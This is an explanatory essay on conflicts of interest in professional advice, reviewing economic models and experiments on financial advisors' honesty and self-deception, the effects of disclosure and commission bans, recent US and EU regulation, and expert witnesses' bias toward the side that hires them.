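A client has to decide whether to act, for instance by selling his business, and he starts out thinking that acting is as likely to be right as wrong. Half of all advisors are biased and always say "act". The other half are honest, and their advice is right 80% of the time. Suppose an advisor says "act" and this proves to be right. Every biased advisor would have said so, but only 80% of the honest ones would have, so the probability that she is honest is now

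(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

Her advice to act was good, but the client now trusts her less than the 50% he started with. If the advice had proved wrong, his trust would have fallen to 17%. If she had said "don't act", it would have risen to 100%, even if that advice had turned out badly, because biased advisors never say "don't act".

This matters the next time he consults her. Suppose he asks her another question of the same kind and she says "act". If he is certain that she is honest, he will put the chance that acting is right at 80%. If he thinks there is only a 44% chance that she is honest, he will put it at 59%. An advisor who cares more about the next question than the current one may therefore say "don't act" now even though she believes he should act.

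Morris gives the example of a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She is not a racist, but racists would oppose the policy too. She may recommend affirmative action anyway, so that the policy maker will keep listening to her about other things.

The lie becomes less useful as more honest advisors tell it. If honest advisors say "act" only half the time when they believe it, the client's trust in an advisor who says "act" and is right falls to 29% instead of 44%. Honest advisors then have even more reason to avoid saying "act", and the client learns less and less from "don't act". In Morris's model, this can continue until advice conveys no information.

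Reputation also has benefits that the example leaves out. A biased advisor may sometimes say "don't act" to be believed later, and the client gradually learns whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. That loss also depends on the client doubting only the advisor's motives. In *Good Lies*, the client is also unsure of her competence, so a correct "act" counts in her favor as a sign of skill. Even advisors who care a lot about their reputations can then still be honest.

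### A test with biased and unbiased consultants

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested several of these predictions in 2011 on 80 Indiana University undergraduates, half playing consultants and half playing clients. In each round, the consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was good, and recommended one of them. The client could choose either project or take an alternative worth a random amount between $0 and $10. Normally the good project was worth $10 to the client and the bad one nothing. The consultant earned nothing if the client took the alternative, so even an "unbiased" consultant wanted the client to choose one of the projects.

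Each student played ten rounds in each of four conditions, with a new anonymous partner every round within a condition. In the first, the consultant earned $8 whichever project the client chose. In the second, she earned $10 for A and $5 for B, and the client knew it. In the third, she was equally likely to be on either pay scheme, and only she knew which. In the fourth, her pay was again the same for both projects, but B was worth only $5 to the client when it was the good project. The table shows results from the last five rounds of each condition. The first two columns show how often consultants recommended a project when the other was good.

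| Condition | False advice for A | False advice for B | Clients who followed advice for A | Clients who followed advice for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| More pay for A, client knows | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Pay hidden, consultant biased | 56% | 19% | 52% (both types) | 72% (both types) |
| Pay hidden, consultant unbiased | 13% | 51% | as above | as above |
| Equal pay, A worth more to client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

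Even the consultants with a known bias were useful. When B was good, they falsely recommended A in 41% of rounds and gave up the extra pay in the other 59%. Clients discounted their advice too heavily. Given how often the consultants lied, clients would have earned most by following 68% of the recommendations for A, but they followed only 45%.

Morris's prediction came true when pay was hidden. Unbiased consultants earned the same from either project, but when A was good they still recommended B about half the time, because clients were suspicious of A. They did this much less in the early rounds and learned it with practice. Clients barely noticed, and followed 72% of the recommendations for B when 66% would have been best.

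The highest rate of false advice for either project was 62%, for A in the last condition, even though every consultant had equal pay and every client knew it. Clients were more likely to accept A because it could be worth more to them, so consultants recommended it even when it was worthless. Removing the commission and disclosing its removal did not stop consultants from telling clients what they were inclined to hear.

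Of the 40 consultants, seven lied at least 80% of the time when they stood to gain by it, and eight lied less than 20% of the time. Those who lied more often earned more, by about 40 cents for every 10 percentage points. But as in Crawford and Sobel's model, both sides would have gained if consultants had been unable to lie. If all the consultants had been honest and all the clients had believed them, consultants would have averaged $29.25 instead of $22.02, and clients $37.50 instead of about $27. Clients would have averaged $20 if they had ignored every recommendation.

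The experiment had only four sessions, and because students within a session influenced each other, Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as one independent observation. All of their predictions about lying held in every session, but the evidence that clients fail to see through unbiased consultants is much weaker. Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, so some of the extra lying by biased consultants in the third condition may have come from practice in the second. Chung and Harbaugh take their results to support telling clients about conflicts of interest, though they note an earlier experiment in which advisors lied more once clients knew about the conflict.

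### Agreeing in order to look competent

An advisor whose honesty nobody questions may still worry about looking incompetent. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) argued that managers who want to seem smart will sometimes say what others expect, regardless of what they know, a behavior called reputational herding.

Suppose half of all analysts are skilled and always see the truth, while the rest are right only half the time. One analyst has already told a client to buy a stock, and a second has found reasons to sell. If the client assumes that both speak honestly, the second analyst will look better if she agrees, because two skilled analysts always agree. The client will put the chance that she is skilled at 60% if she agrees and 33% if she does not. Until the truth comes out, she is better off saying "buy". If she does, the client will get a second recommendation that leaves out what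 she found.

This happens even without a side stake, so banning commissions would not prevent it. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen (2001) studied the problem in groups of experts who all want the same decision but differ in ability. According to a summary of their work by Beniers and colleagues, the order in which the experts speak affects how much of their information they reveal. A client who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for it before the second analyst has heard the first.

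## Do conflicted financial advisors deceive their clients or themselves?

In most economic models of advice, an advisor who misleads her client knows the truth and misreports it. A real advisor who recommends an expensive fund may be doing the same, or she may believe the fund is worth the money.

### What advisors recommend

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained mystery shoppers with investment portfolios to financial advisors. The advisors worked in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *think twice about that financial advisor* (2012). Some portfolios reflected a mistake that suits an advisor on commission, such as chasing returns (buying whatever has gone up lately). Others, such as one made up of very cheap index funds, went against the advisor's interests. An index fund holds the shares in a market index without trying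 to pick winners, so it charges little and leaves little to pay an advisor.

The shoppers with index funds provide the clearest test. They already had the kind of diversified, low-fee portfolio that most finance academics recommend to ordinary investors, so a good advisor would have recommended few changes. The advisors still pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees to have managers pick the investments. They also encouraged shoppers to buy investments that had recently done well.

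Records of real trades show the effect of commissions more directly. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015) examines Canadian funds that penalize clients for selling early. When a client puts $10,000 into such a fund, the fund company typically pays the advisor $500 at once and $50 a year after that. The client's penalty for selling starts at 5% and falls to zero after seven years. The advisor can then earn more by moving the client's money. She gets a second $500 if she sells him another fund of the same kind, and her yearly payment usually doubles to $100 if she sells him a version without the penalty.

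In an ordinary month, clients sold between 1% and 2% of the holdings they still had in these funds, but sales jumped in the month when the penalty expired. Few of the clients who sold that month seem to have been waiting to take out cash or change their investment strategy. Of those who sold at the seven-year mark, 88.5% bought another fund, compared with 70.9% in other months. Of those who bought again, 87.6% chose a fund of the same type, compared with 37.5% in other months. These trades raised the advisors' pay but did little for the clients.

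The trades also harmed clients less than they might have. Advisors put clients into another fund with a penalty in 17.7% of these switches, compared with 78% of earlier ones. They usually chose the version that paid them 1% a year instead of 0.5%. The client might owe some tax on the sale, but the fund company paid the larger commission. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that clients still lose in the end, because their fees pay for every commission.

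### What advisors buy for themselves

ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from a behavioral research group that worked on the mystery-shopper study, puts the cost of conflicts of interest to American investors at $17 billion a year, or about 1% lower returns for each person affected. An estimate like this assumes that advisors would choose better funds if nobody paid them to choose worse ones. Their own investments are a good test of that assumption.

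*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018; published in the Journal of Finance in 2021) uses records from two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and the personal accounts of 3,276 advisors. These advisors could recommend any mutual fund, and Canadian law did not require them to put their clients' interests first. Clients could not see an advisor's account unless the advisor showed it to them. An advisor who knew that index funds were better than the funds she recommended could therefore have bought them for herself without her clients knowing.

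| | Clients | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in index and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average yearly fund charge | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Past-year performance rank of funds bought (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary taxable accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly shortfall against passive investments, after all fees and commissions | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |

The advisors had the same habits as their clients, and most of these habits were slightly stronger. The last row compares each group's returns with those of passive investments of similar risk, and both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less. If passive investments earned 5%, these portfolios would have earned about 2%, and $100,000 would have grown over 20 years to about $149,000 instead of $265,000.

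The advisors' shortfall would have been larger without the commissions they earned on their own purchases. After deducting only the funds' regular charges, the advisors trailed passive investments by 3.7 percentage points a year, compared with 3.1 for their clients.

This comparison may be unfair to the advisors, since some clients would otherwise have left their money in the bank. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, estimate that having an advisor led households to put 30 percentage points more of their savings into risky assets. If shares earn 6% a year more than safe assets, that is worth 1.8% a year. But the clients paid 1.7% a year more than they would have for a fund that adjusts its mix of shares and bonds to the investor's age, so the fees took nearly all of the gain.

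Clients and advisors might have resembled each other because investors seek out like-minded advisors. To check, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose advisor had died, retired or left the business. Firms usually transferred these clients as a group, so most did not choose their new advisor. Before the switch, only about 1% of a client's purchases matched a purchase by the future advisor within a month. Afterward, the share more than quadrupled, to nearly what it had been with the old advisor, so the clients were evidently following their advisors.

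### Were the advisors keeping up appearances?

A cynical advisor might buy expensive funds just to tell clients she owns them, and this could pay well. In the 2015 draft, the average advisor had about $127,000 of her own money at the firm and looked after about $5.1 million for clients. A 3% shortfall on her own money would cost her about $3,800 a year. At the median rate, commissions on her clients' money would come to about $28,000 a year before the firm took its share.

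The 2018 manuscript tests this explanation with more than 400 advisors who left the industry, nearly 90% of whom kept an account at their old firm. They no longer had clients to impress, but they kept buying actively managed funds, with fees that ranked as high within their asset class as before. They still chased returns, though slightly less, and traded more often than they had as advisors. Their average fund fee fell by 0.14 percentage points, but only because they moved some money into bonds and similar investments, where fund fees are lower.

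Two further tests also suggest that advisors believed their own advice. Advisors with a lot of their own money at risk followed their advice most closely, even though they would have lost the most money by following it just for appearances. Linnainmaa and colleagues also calculated that the average advisor would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying her clients' portfolios exactly. The funds that advisors bought only for themselves had higher charges and better recent performance than the ones they bought only for clients. An advisor who was only pretending to believe her advice would have no reason to buy bad funds that none of her clients held.

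Most of these advisors therefore seem to have meant what they said. They lost about as much per dollar as their clients did, but sharing the losses did not correct their beliefs. Like their clients, they never saw how much money they would have had in an index fund.

The market also did not remove the advisors who were wrong. Those who bought the most expensive and least diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than the others. Taleb and Sandis expect people with a stake in their own mistakes to drop out eventually, as reckless drivers do. But losing money on her own bad advice drives an advisor out of business only if she runs out of money or her clients leave. These advisors could live on commissions, and their clients could not easily tell that the advice was bad.

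For the same reason, removing commissions would recover only part of the clients' loss. Even if the clients had received the commissions their advisors kept, they would still have trailed passive investments by about 2.3 percentage points a year. A ban on commissions, such as those in Australia and the United Kingdom, would not close that gap if advisors kept choosing the same funds.

### How far the Canadian result reaches

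The 2015 draft also compared advisors with one another. Differences in their pay explained 0.4% of the variation in how much their clients chased returns. Adding the advisors' own return chasing raised the share explained to 11.2%. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that beliefs matter more than conflicts of interest. But nearly all of these advisors worked for commissions, so comparing them would not reveal a bias that commissions gave all of them equally.

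The 2018 manuscript does not rule out conflicts of interest, and notes that advisors at other firms or in other countries may behave differently. It cites work by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar on life insurance in India, and by Egan on complex investment products, in which brokers sold customers products that were plainly worse than an available alternative. It also cites Levitt and Syverson's finding that American real estate agents keep their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. Those agents apparently knew that waiting would bring a better price. They could also see the sale price within months, whereas it takes many years of returns to show that a fund was a poor choice.

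An honest advisor can also be part of a firm's conflict of interest. A firm that earns more from expensive funds can hire people who believe in those funds and will recommend them without lying. This doesn't explain the Canadian advisors' beliefs, because they were independent franchisees whom the firms barely screened, but it could matter at a bank that picks its own staff.

### How a commission can change a belief

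The Canadian records show that advisors believed in expensive funds, but not why. They may have believed in them because people who earn money by recommending something come to think well of it.

*Bribing the Self* (2020), by the economists Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen, tested whether conflicted advisors deceive their clients or themselves. Advisors recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they looked at the investments, and others only after they had looked and formed an opinion. Those who learned about it before looking were more likely to recommend the investment that paid the commission.

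When they gave their advice, both groups knew the same facts and stood to earn the same commission. If they had been lying purely for money, the order in which they learned these things should not have mattered. The order does matter if people lean toward the profitable answer while making up their minds. An advisor who has already concluded that the other investment is better cannot earn the commission without knowing that she is giving bad advice. Working advisors seldom have this protection, because they usually know what each product pays long before they meet a particular client.

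A belief formed this way can persist after the commission ends. Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, asked advisors to recommend one of three gambles to a client who knew nothing about the odds. One gamble was so risky that few people would want it, and some advisors earned a small bonus for recommending it. All the advisors then chose a gamble for themselves and advised a second client, this time with no bonus.

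*Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) reports that more than half of the advisors with the bonus recommended the risky gamble to the first client, while almost none of the others did. When the advisors chose for themselves, slightly less than 10% of those who had never had a bonus took the risky gamble, and those from the bonus group were almost three times as likely to take it. The bonus group also recommended it to the second client 30% of the time, although they no longer gained by doing so, while the other group still almost never did.

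Chen and Gesche's explanation is that people don't like to think of themselves as corruptible. An advisor who recommended the risky gamble for a bonus and then avoided it herself would have to admit the bonus had swayed her. If she decides the gamble is quite good, she can take it herself, recommend it again and keep a clear conscience.

Some of these advisors deceived their clients but not themselves. Of every 100 advisors with the bonus, more than 50 recommended the risky gamble but fewer than 30 chose it for themselves, so more than 20 recommended a gamble they then turned down. The same small payment led some people to give advice they did not believe and others to believe what they advised. The experiment was short and used simple gambles, so it cannot show whether such beliefs would fade over a few months or grow stronger over a career.

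### Deceit, self-deception or an old mistake

The Canadian records suggest a third possibility, that many advisors held their beliefs before anyone paid them a commission. Some had been clients of the same firms before they became advisors. As clients, they had already chased returns, slightly more than they did later, and bought funds that were about as expensive. There was no sign that their investing got worse once they started to earn commissions. Some of them may have picked up these habits from their own advisors or in other jobs at the firm, but not by selling funds to clients.

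The 2015 draft offers a plausible reason. Someone who thinks investing only requires buying a few index funds is unlikely to become a financial advisor, because they would have little to sell. The profession attracts people who think skilled managers beat the market. Commissions can then bias the advice the public receives without changing any advisor's mind, because they let people earn a living from a mistaken belief.

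Deceit is the more plausible explanation for the trades at the seven-year mark, because their timing followed the advisors' pay and it is hard to think of an investment reason to sell a fund in its 84th month and buy a similar one. The choice of expensive funds looks mostly sincere, since advisors made the same choice with their own money and kept making it after they retired. One advisor could easily believe in active management and still move a client from one version of a fund to another because it pays her more.

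### "Do you own this yourself?"

A client who suspects deceit may ask the advisor whether she owns the fund she is recommending. The advisor has some reason to answer truthfully, since lying about her investments could get her into legal trouble. But a truthful "no" is not much of a warning, because most recommended funds would get the same answer. At the time of purchase, advisors in the Canadian records neither held nor were buying about three-quarters of the funds their clients bought. The funds that both bought were not much cheaper than the rest.

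An advisor who truthfully says she owns a fund can also mislead a client, because she may own it on better terms. If she puts $10,000 of her own money into a fund with a 5% sales commission, she gets back about $390 of the $500 commission after her firm takes its share, while a client gets none of it back. In the 2015 draft's data, advisors who bought the same fund as a client chose the version with the same fee structure only 45% of the time. The client should therefore ask which version the advisor owns and what she paid for it after commissions.

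An advisor who is sincerely mistaken about a fund can truthfully say she chose it for herself, but her answer doesn't help the client. It shows that she believes in the fund, and the client may take that as evidence that the fund is good. In Chen and Gesche's experiment, nearly 30% of the advisors who had received a bonus could truthfully have said they picked the risky gamble for themselves. About two-thirds of those who picked it would not have done so without the bonus.

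Even a fund that suits the advisor may not suit the client. Foerster and colleagues found that clients' characteristics, including age and risk tolerance, explained only 13% of the differences in how much risk they took. Adding the advisor's identity raised this to 32%, and the best predictor of a client's risk-taking was how much risk the advisor took with her own money.

The client would learn more by asking what the fund costs each year, including everything the advisor receives, and how its returns after those costs compare with those of an index fund of similar risk. A sincere advisor can answer these questions without changing her mind, and the client can check the figures. He could also ask how her own whole portfolio has performed against the same index. Clients of advisors whose own investments performed in the bottom tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients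 of those in the top tenth, so her results are some evidence of her judgment even when her honesty is not in doubt.

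## Does disclosing or banning a conflict of interest improve the advice?

Regulators often require advisors to disclose their conflicts of interest, because clients can't ask about a commission they have never heard of. Disclosure costs little and lets advisors go on earning as before. It should also help clients, who can then give the advice less weight. Regulators can take stronger action by banning the payment, or by allowing it but imposing a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty to the client.

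### The jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by asking students to estimate the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. The students, 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, played either advisors or clients through six rounds, each with a different jar holding between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisors examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled these reports and gave one to each client, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Clients earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less as the error grew, and nothing if they missed by more than $5.

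One group of advisors earned money on the same terms as their clients, so they wanted the clients to guess accurately, and the clients knew it. The other advisors earned more the further the client's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Some of their clients knew nothing about this. The rest read, in large bold type directly under the advisor's suggestion, that the advisor's pay depended on how high the client guessed. The experimenters also asked every advisor for a private estimate and paid up to $2 for an accurate one, so they could compare what each advisor believed with what she told her client.

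| Average per round | Advisor wants an accurate guess | Advisor wants a high guess, client doesn't know | Advisor wants a high guess, client knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
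| Advisor's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest roughly doubled the exaggeration. Advisors with a hidden conflict gave estimates about $3 higher than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict about $7 higher. Advisors with a conflict mostly knew they were exaggerating, though they may have come to believe part of it. Their private estimates were about a dollar higher than those of advisors without a conflict, but that difference could easily be chance.

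Clients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough. On average they guessed $6.02 below the suggestion, compared with $3.35 for clients who did not know. The extra discount was $2.67, while the advice had risen by $4.00. Practice with feedback did not help, as clients earned slightly less than before in the last three rounds, when everyone learned the jar's true value after guessing.

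The coin experiment is harder to interpret because students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Clients who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, when the jars were worth $18.16 on average. They still earned the least, because their individual guesses were further off. They missed by $6.69, while someone who guessed $18.16 for every jar would have missed by $5.47. Cain had expected more scattered guesses, since clients who learn of a conflict will differ in how selfish they judge their own advisors to be. The drop in pay among clients who knew about the conflict narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

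Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 261 people and four real houses near the campus that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each client kept the same advisor throughout, and advisors who disclosed a conflict had to write the disclosure by hand. Advisors who wanted accurate guesses suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed a conflict suggested about $255,000. This time clients discounted the advice significantly when they knew about the conflict, and discounting generally brought them closer to the right price. Disclosure still affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

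### Why the warning backfired

Cain and his colleagues propose two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An advisor may strategically inflate her figure because she expects her client to discount it, as in the cheap-talk model. She may also feel less guilty about misleading a trusting client if he has been warned, an effect they call moral licensing. The coin experiment does not show how much each contributed.

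In the model, exaggeration does not fool the client, because he works out what the advisor will do. But real people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the figure they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference. Cain also describes a mock trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median award was $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one, although the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

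A client may not see the disclosure as a warning. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that drug companies' gifts might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine the gifts influencing their own doctor. A client who learns that his advisor has invested in a fund may also conclude that she knows a lot about it.

In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment with two projects, however, biased consultants lied less often when clients knew about the bias. The results may differ because a consultant who can only recommend A or B cannot offset her client's suspicion, whereas an advisor who names a figure can name a higher one. Practice may also partly explain why consultants lied more when the bias was hidden, since those rounds came later. Still, a client who can choose what to ask has some reason to prefer "Which of these two funds is cheaper?" to "How much will this fund earn?"

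### Pressure to take the advice

A client may follow advice even after recognising that it is biased. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and put them in pairs. The client in each pair chose between two dice, A and B, which offered a different prize for each number. Die A was clearly better. Its prizes included a $20 voucher, while nothing on die B was worth more than about $5, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred A.

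Each advisor handed a client a sheet that listed all the prizes and recommended one die, then watched the client choose. Some advisors would get their own roll whatever the client chose, and 93% of them recommended die A. The others would get a roll only if the client chose die B. Some of these advisors had to write on the sheet that they would get nothing if the client chose A.

Most advisors with a conflict recommended B, 77% when it was hidden and 88% when they disclosed it, a difference small enough to be chance. Disclosure made a much larger difference to their clients, 42% of whom chose B when the conflict was hidden and 76% when it was disclosed. The clients who were told of the conflict could see every prize, so they did not lack information, and they trusted the advice less than the other clients did. But they also reported a stronger wish to help the advisor and more discomfort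 at turning her down. They knew from the disclosure what she wanted, and she was there to see what they chose. Sah and colleagues compare them to people who give money to a panhandler they would have crossed the street to avoid.

The stakes were small. Someone may well give up a $20 voucher to please a stranger but refuse to give up $56,000 of his retirement savings. On the other hand, a client who has known his advisor for years may find it harder to disappoint her than a stranger.

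In later experiments, Sah and colleagues found that clients felt less of the pressure when someone other than the advisor told them about the conflict, when the advisor and client did not both know that the other knew, when the client could change his mind later, and when he could decide in private. A regulator could apply these findings by having the fund company mail the disclosure to the client's home and giving him a week to cancel, rather than only requiring the advisor to mention her commission in person.

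### Advisors who can refuse the money

The advisors in these experiments could not turn down the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested advisors with and without that option. Each advisor knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. Her client saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if he estimated the number of filled dots to within 10. In the first experiment, every advisor earned $5 if the client's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. In the second, each advisor could choose to earn either $10 for an estimate at least 100 too high, which created a conflict, or $5 for an accurate estimate, which did not.

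| | No choice, hidden | No choice, disclosed | Choice, hidden | Choice, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Average advice, in dots above the truth | 29 | 92 | 62 | 8 |
| Clients within 10 dots of the truth | 27% | 13% | 14% | 35% |
| Client's average pay | $1.37 | $0.65 | $0.71 | $1.73 |

When advisors could not refuse a conflict of interest, disclosing it tripled the bias in their advice. Their clients also earned about half as much, though the evidence for that drop is weak. When advisors could refuse the conflict, disclosure had the opposite effect. Two-thirds of those who would have had to disclose it refused it, and clients earned more than twice as much.

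Advisors who accepted the conflict of interest earned $3.33 on average, while those who refused it earned $1.79. About three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason. Among those who accepted, advisors who had to disclose the conflict did not exaggerate more than those who did not disclose it, so moral licensing seems to have disappeared. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that advisors can more easily excuse themselves for a conflict imposed on them than for one they chose.

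In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, 39% accepted the conflict of interest when nobody would know, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as mandatory disclosure because clients learned when an advisor had declined to disclose, and could infer that she had a conflict. Outside a laboratory, few clients would notice that an advisor had said nothing.

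Doctors can also refuse money, and American laws that require disclosure of drug companies' payments to them have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes several studies of these laws. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose among those who had accepted more, so disclosure seems to have deterred the doctors who had least to lose by refusing. The federal law of 2012 made little difference to the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In Massachusetts, a disclosure law led doctors to prescribe fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. Doctors who had merely stopped favoring the companies' brands should have prescribed more generics, so the change is hard to read as a simple gain in honesty.

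Whether a financial advisor can avoid a conflict of interest depends on how her firm pays her. Like the advisors in the coin experiment, a broker paid only in commissions has to accept the conflict or leave her job. A broker who could charge clients a fee instead can avoid the conflict and have nothing to disclose. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to work where advisors can earn a living without commissions.

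### Banning the payment

The United Kingdom banned commissions on investment advice in 2013. A ban avoids both problems with disclosure, since the client has no commission to discount for or feel guilty about. But advisors who believe in expensive funds, as most of the Canadian advisors seem to have done, may keep recommending them when paid by fee instead.

The fee can also create a new conflict of interest. Suppose an advisor charges 1% a year of the money she manages, and a client with $100,000 asks whether he should use it to pay off his mortgage. If he does, she loses $1,000 a year. So although she no longer has a reason to favor a particular fund, she has a reason to advise against paying off the mortgage. A flat or hourly fee would avoid this.

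The usual objection to a ban on commissions is that people with small savings will lose access to advice. A client who invests $2,000 at a 5% commission pays the advisor $100 and may never see a bill. A flat fee of $300 would take 15% of his savings, so he would probably go without advice. A client with $100,000 would pay $5,000 in commission, so the flat fee would save him $4,700. A ban can therefore help wealthier clients while leaving poorer ones without an advisor.

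How much the poorer client loses depends on what the advice was worth. Foerster and colleagues estimate that fees took nearly all of what Canadian clients gained from having an advisor, so the client with $2,000 would lose only about $2 a year by going without. But those estimates count only fees and the return from taking more risk. Someone with $2,000 may have more to gain from advice about debts or taxes than about funds, and commissions on funds never gave advisors much reason to help with debts or taxes.

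### Who owes a duty of loyalty

A fiduciary duty lets the advisor keep her commission but allows the client to sue if she puts it ahead of his interests. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the American law on workplace retirement savings, requires a fiduciary to be both loyal and prudent. Loyalty mainly concerns whether her advice is sincere, while prudence mainly concerns whether it is accurate. The duty is therefore broader than a ban on commissions, at least on paper. An advisor who believes in an expensive fund but has never compared it with a cheaper one may be loyal, but a court could still find her imprudent.

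American regulators and the financial industry have argued for more than a decade about which advisors owe this duty. According to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026), the dispute is about one-time advice on a rollover, where a worker moves his savings out of his employer's 401(k) retirement plan. A 1975 regulation sets five conditions, including that the advisor gives the client advice regularly. She is a fiduciary only if she meets all five, as Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* explains. A broker who advises a retiring worker once, even about his life savings, can easily fall outside the definition.

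A 2024 Labor Department rule would have extended the fiduciary duty to rollovers, but two federal courts in Texas struck it down. On March 18, 2026, the department deleted the rule, restored the 1975 test, and said it had no current plans to write another rule (US Department of Labor, 2026). It argued that the 2024 rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries where no "relationship of trust and confidence" existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the states still supervise these brokers and agents.

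The department's distinction makes sense if the duty is meant to protect existing trust, but less sense if it is meant to protect clients from bad advice. As Hardin argues, an advisor who hopes to keep a client has her own reason to look after him. An advisor who will see him only once lacks that reason, yet the restored test exempts her from the duty.

### Commissions in the European Union

European Union law already bans commissions for advisors who call themselves independent, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). Other advisors can still receive them. The European Commission proposed extending the ban to "execution-only" sales, in which the client buys without advice. This would still have allowed most commission-paid advice. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the proposal in June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*.

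In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on the Retail Investment Strategy, which kept commissions legal but added conditions. According to *Political Agreement on the EU Retail Investment Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, advisors would have to ensure that any commission brought the client a tangible benefit and show its cost separately from other charges. The first condition goes beyond disclosure because it doesn't rely on clients to work out how the commission affected the advice.

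The Parliament unexpectedly rejected the investor-protection part of the package on November 12, 2026, by 300 votes to 286. The Social Democrat René Repasi objected that it lacked a ban on commissions and would have overloaded consumers with information, according to *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* in the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The conservative Markus Ferber, by contrast, objected to new layers of regulation. The fund industry's association, EFAMA, had also urged members to vote no in its *Open letter to MEPs on RIS*, partly because of the added complexity. In a separate vote, members approved clearer information sheets on the risks, costs and expected returns of investment products. These will help clients compare funds but do not change what their advisors earn.

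EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a bulletin from the Parliament's research service, reports that the rejected directive is now with the Council. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a lobbying consultant's newsletter that is openly critical of the industry, describes a new compromise paper, "RIS Essentials". It would drop the test of whether commissions benefit clients and an annual statement of the total commissions had cost them. The statement would have been better than most disclosures because clients could have read it at home, without their advisor watching.

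## Do expert witnesses lean toward the side that hires them?

Bans on commissions are meant to stop advisors from depending on people who want a particular answer, but American courts accept that dependence. In most lawsuits, each side picks and pays its own expert witness, such as a doctor or an engineer, to help the judge or jury with a technical question. Professional codes require these experts to be impartial. Psychologists use the term adversarial allegiance for experts' tendency to reach findings that favor the side that hired them.

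### Why court records cannot settle the question

Some American states can keep control of a sex offender after his sentence ends if a court finds him too dangerous to release. At these civil commitment trials, psychologists for the two sides often score the same man on the same test. A common one is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which rates psychopathic traits on a scale from 0 to 40. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues compared scores from 23 such trials in Texas. The state's experts gave an average score of about 26, and the defense's experts gave about 18. The state's expert scored the man more than six points higher than the defense's expert in 14 trials, and more than six points lower in none.

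Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that a gap like this could arise either because the experts drifted toward their employers after being hired or because the lawyers hired experts who already leaned their way.

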